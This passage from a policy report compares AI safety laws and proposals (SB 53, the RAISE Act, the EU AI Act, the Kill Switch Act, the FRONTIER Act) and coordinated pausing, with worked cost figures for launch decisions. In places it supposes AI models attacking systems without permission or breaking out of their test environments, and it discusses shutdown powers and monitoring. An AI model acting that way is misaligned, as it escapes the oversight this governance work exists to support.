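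The company still writes its own criteria, as in California, and is the first to judge whether the model meets them. Unlike in California, a regulator can challenge that judgement. In August 2026 the EU gained powers to inspect models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers, as reported in *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. These powers are only a few months old, and they do not stop a company from launching a model elsewhere while it argues with the EU.

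| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer hold the model after a bad result? | Only if its own framework says so | Only if its own framework says so | Under the Code, yes, if it judges the risk unacceptable |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, enforcement powers in August 2026 |
| Enforcer | California's Attorney General | New York's Attorney General | European Commission |
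| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### What the penalties do to the decision

California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which equals about 14 hours of delay on the earlier rough estimate that waiting costs a developer $50 million a month. In the first worked example, after a bad result from the noisy test, the company's expected loss was $114 million if it launched and $200 million if it waited. A guaranteed $1 million fine for launching would raise the first figure to $115 million, so the company would still expect to lose less by launching.

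A European fine could change the decision. The maximum fine is 3% of annual revenue, or $1.2 billion for a company with revenue of $40 billion. If the company sees a 10% chance of that fine, the expected cost of launching rises by $120 million to $234 million, and without a close rival the company waits. With a close rival, waiting costs $400 million, so the company launches unless it puts the chance of the maximum fine above about 24%. For a large penalty to work, the regulator must therefore be able to understand the test evidence and willing to act on it.

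### Federal review and proposals in the United States

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that American state bills and foreign laws repeatedly call for the same measures, including safety frameworks, publication and risk assessment. In 2026 the US federal government began to consider going further by giving officials the power to stop a model.

So far the federal government has only a voluntary process for reviewing new frontier models. President Trump signed an executive order setting up the agency reviews, Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call in June. Two months later, the government still had not published the details, according to Axios. A developer can decline the review, and outsiders cannot tell what happens if a model does badly.

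A review can be compulsory without its result being binding. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a June proposal that would require CAISI, the government's testing centre, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed the deadline, the developer could launch without waiting for the result. An understaffed evaluator would therefore have less influence when several companies were launching at once.

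Later that summer, members of Congress introduced two bills that would let officials intervene directly. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, soon after the Hugging Face breach became public. The bill would require developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut off their most powerful systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. It would apply to AI companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to a report reposted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026). Its main provisions don't require developers to pass a test before launching a system, so it is better suited to emergencies than to ordinary launch decisions.

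The other bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would address the weakness of rules that companies write for themselves. An official in the Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and an outside auditor would check each year whether the company had followed its own framework. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier.

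A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it could show that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. Verifiers would therefore have a strong reason to put bad results in writing. That is a better incentive than today's evaluators have, since they rely on developers for access. A developer might still look for the most lenient licensed verifier.

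A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains that the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even inside the company. Disobeying such an order could bring a civil penalty of up to $10 million and possibly criminal liability, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. Executives might fear prosecution more than the fine.

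In less urgent cases, the developer would still decide. Under the bill, safeguards count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a company expects its model to bring $5 billion in benefits and carry a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the model passes. This standard includes the public's losses, but the company supplies the estimates, and a more optimistic forecast of the benefits would justify a greater danger. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the bill leaves this cost-benefit analysis to companies with a strong incentive to launch.

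The FRONTIER Act was pending in a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. It would stop states from passing new laws on some of the subjects it covers. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) had objected to similar wording in a June draft by the same sponsors. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful on balance because it overrode so many state laws. One bill at risk from such wording, described in IAPP's *A view from DC*, would require independent audits and had just passed the Illinois legislature.

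### Proving the danger to a court

Anthropic has moved towards supporting a narrower government power to block AI models. In June it proposed that governments be able to block dangerous deployments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite a passage that would override state laws.

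| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| June draft by the FRONTIER Act's sponsors | A court, at the request of a state or federal attorney general | A verifier finds the model too dangerous to release |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The system can cause catastrophic harm |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk |
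| Anthropic's October draft | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk |

The "imminent" standard in Anthropic's draft is hard for an alignment test to meet. If the government had gone to court under that draft with the UK AI Security Institute's findings on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI could have raised every objection to the test. The government would have had to overcome them all before the release date, a burden of proof similar to the one Thiokol's engineers faced before the Challenger launch.

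States can also sue under existing law and ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. Florida has requested one against OpenAI. An injunction can bind a company more tightly than a capped fine because a judge can keep punishing a company that disobeys. But judges usually want evidence that someone is being harmed or soon will be, and a test score alone may not persuade them.

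### How an agreement lowers the cost of waiting

A law penalizes a company for launching after a bad result. An agreement among developers reduces what the company loses by waiting, because much of that loss goes to rivals that keep working. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) said industry leaders increasingly agreed that a slowdown might be necessary, but could not risk slowing down alone.

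Suppose a joint pause in the first worked example would cost each company only $100 million, because no rival gets ahead. A failure costs $500 million, so the company should now wait if the chance of failure is above 20%. A bad result from the noisy test puts that chance at 23%, so even this weak evidence is enough to stop the launch. With a racing rival, the company would have ignored a much stronger result.

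Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* that AI developers pause work together when a model fails one of their tests for dangerous capabilities. The model's developer would pause certain work and notify the others, who would pause related work. The developers would then study the danger and add protections, and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

The paper describes four ways to organise a pause after a model fails a test. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement to pause, or all use one auditor and pause if any of their models fails its tests. A law could also require the tests and the pause. The scheme concerns capability tests, but developers could add alignment failures, such as a model attacking systems without permission.

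The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July 2026 was less specific. It called on the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison later counted 1,324 signatories, who included chief executives and chief scientists. They wanted the means to slow down if that ever became necessary, not an immediate pause, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

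Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the letter and went further in a September essay, "An Alien Mind". He wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The industry-wide limits he proposed would slow OpenAI without making it fall behind its competitors.

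Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said on X that pacing meant giving developers enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not imposing a fixed delay. A pause triggered by a test fits this definition because the company could resume as soon as it had dealt with the problem.

### Objections to a joint pause

Antitrust law is the most immediate obstacle. Competitors that agree to hold back their products resemble a cartel, which restricts supply to keep prices high. Alaga and Schuett identified this as a particular problem for their scheme. A statute requiring the pause would largely avoid this problem, because each company would be obeying the law rather than a private agreement with its rivals. An independent auditor could also reduce the need for competitors to discuss their plans with each other, though their agreement to obey the auditor might still raise legal questions.

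Even a lawful agreement does little if its members can cheat. Journalists would notice a new product, but a company could stop selling models and keep training them in secret. Inspectors would need to see how a company uses its computers and internal models, and to judge whether it had fixed the fault that caused the pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length and strength of the companies' own efforts would depend on market pressure and on "how hard it is to verify alignment internally".

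A pause that covered only American companies would leave Chinese developers free to catch up, and most of them publish too few safety results to reassure anyone. In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, Kraus (2025) wrote that competition with China and the Trump administration's dislike of international regulation had weakened earlier cooperation. He also noted that, under the previous administration, the American and Chinese presidents had agreed to limit the use of AI in nuclear decisions. That agreement covered a narrow danger that both governments feared. A shared rule on models that break out of their test environments might be easier to agree on than a general slowdown, though compliance would be harder to check.

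Some critics suspect that the largest companies want rules that protect them from competition. The AI Daily Brief collected this complaint after the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, along with the charge that the companies were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. That charge overlooks the disadvantage of stopping alone, which is the reason for an agreement. Whether the rules would limit competition depends on how they treat smaller firms. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers are only for the very largest developers, so a start-up would not have to pay for one. A joint pause is harder to design fairly, because one that binds newcomers preserves the leaders' lead, but the leaders may refuse to join if newcomers are exempt.

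The tests may be too immature to carry legal weight. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argued that the tests needed for catastrophic risk did not yet exist, and supported licensing private verifiers partly so that they would invent them. A joint pause makes this problem worse, because a false alarm at one company stops every company in the agreement.

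In the first worked example, the noisy test flagged 350 of 1,000 models. If four developers each test a model with it, and the results are independent, there is an 82% chance that at least one model fails and all four companies stop. With the sharp test, which flagged 125 of 1,000, the chance is 41%. Most companies would soon leave an agreement that halted their work in four rounds out of five. To reduce false alarms, the agreement could pause only the developer of the flagged model at first, and pause its rivals only if the model also fails a second test by a different evaluator. This would let some real faults through, and the second evaluator would need more time with the model than most evaluators now get.
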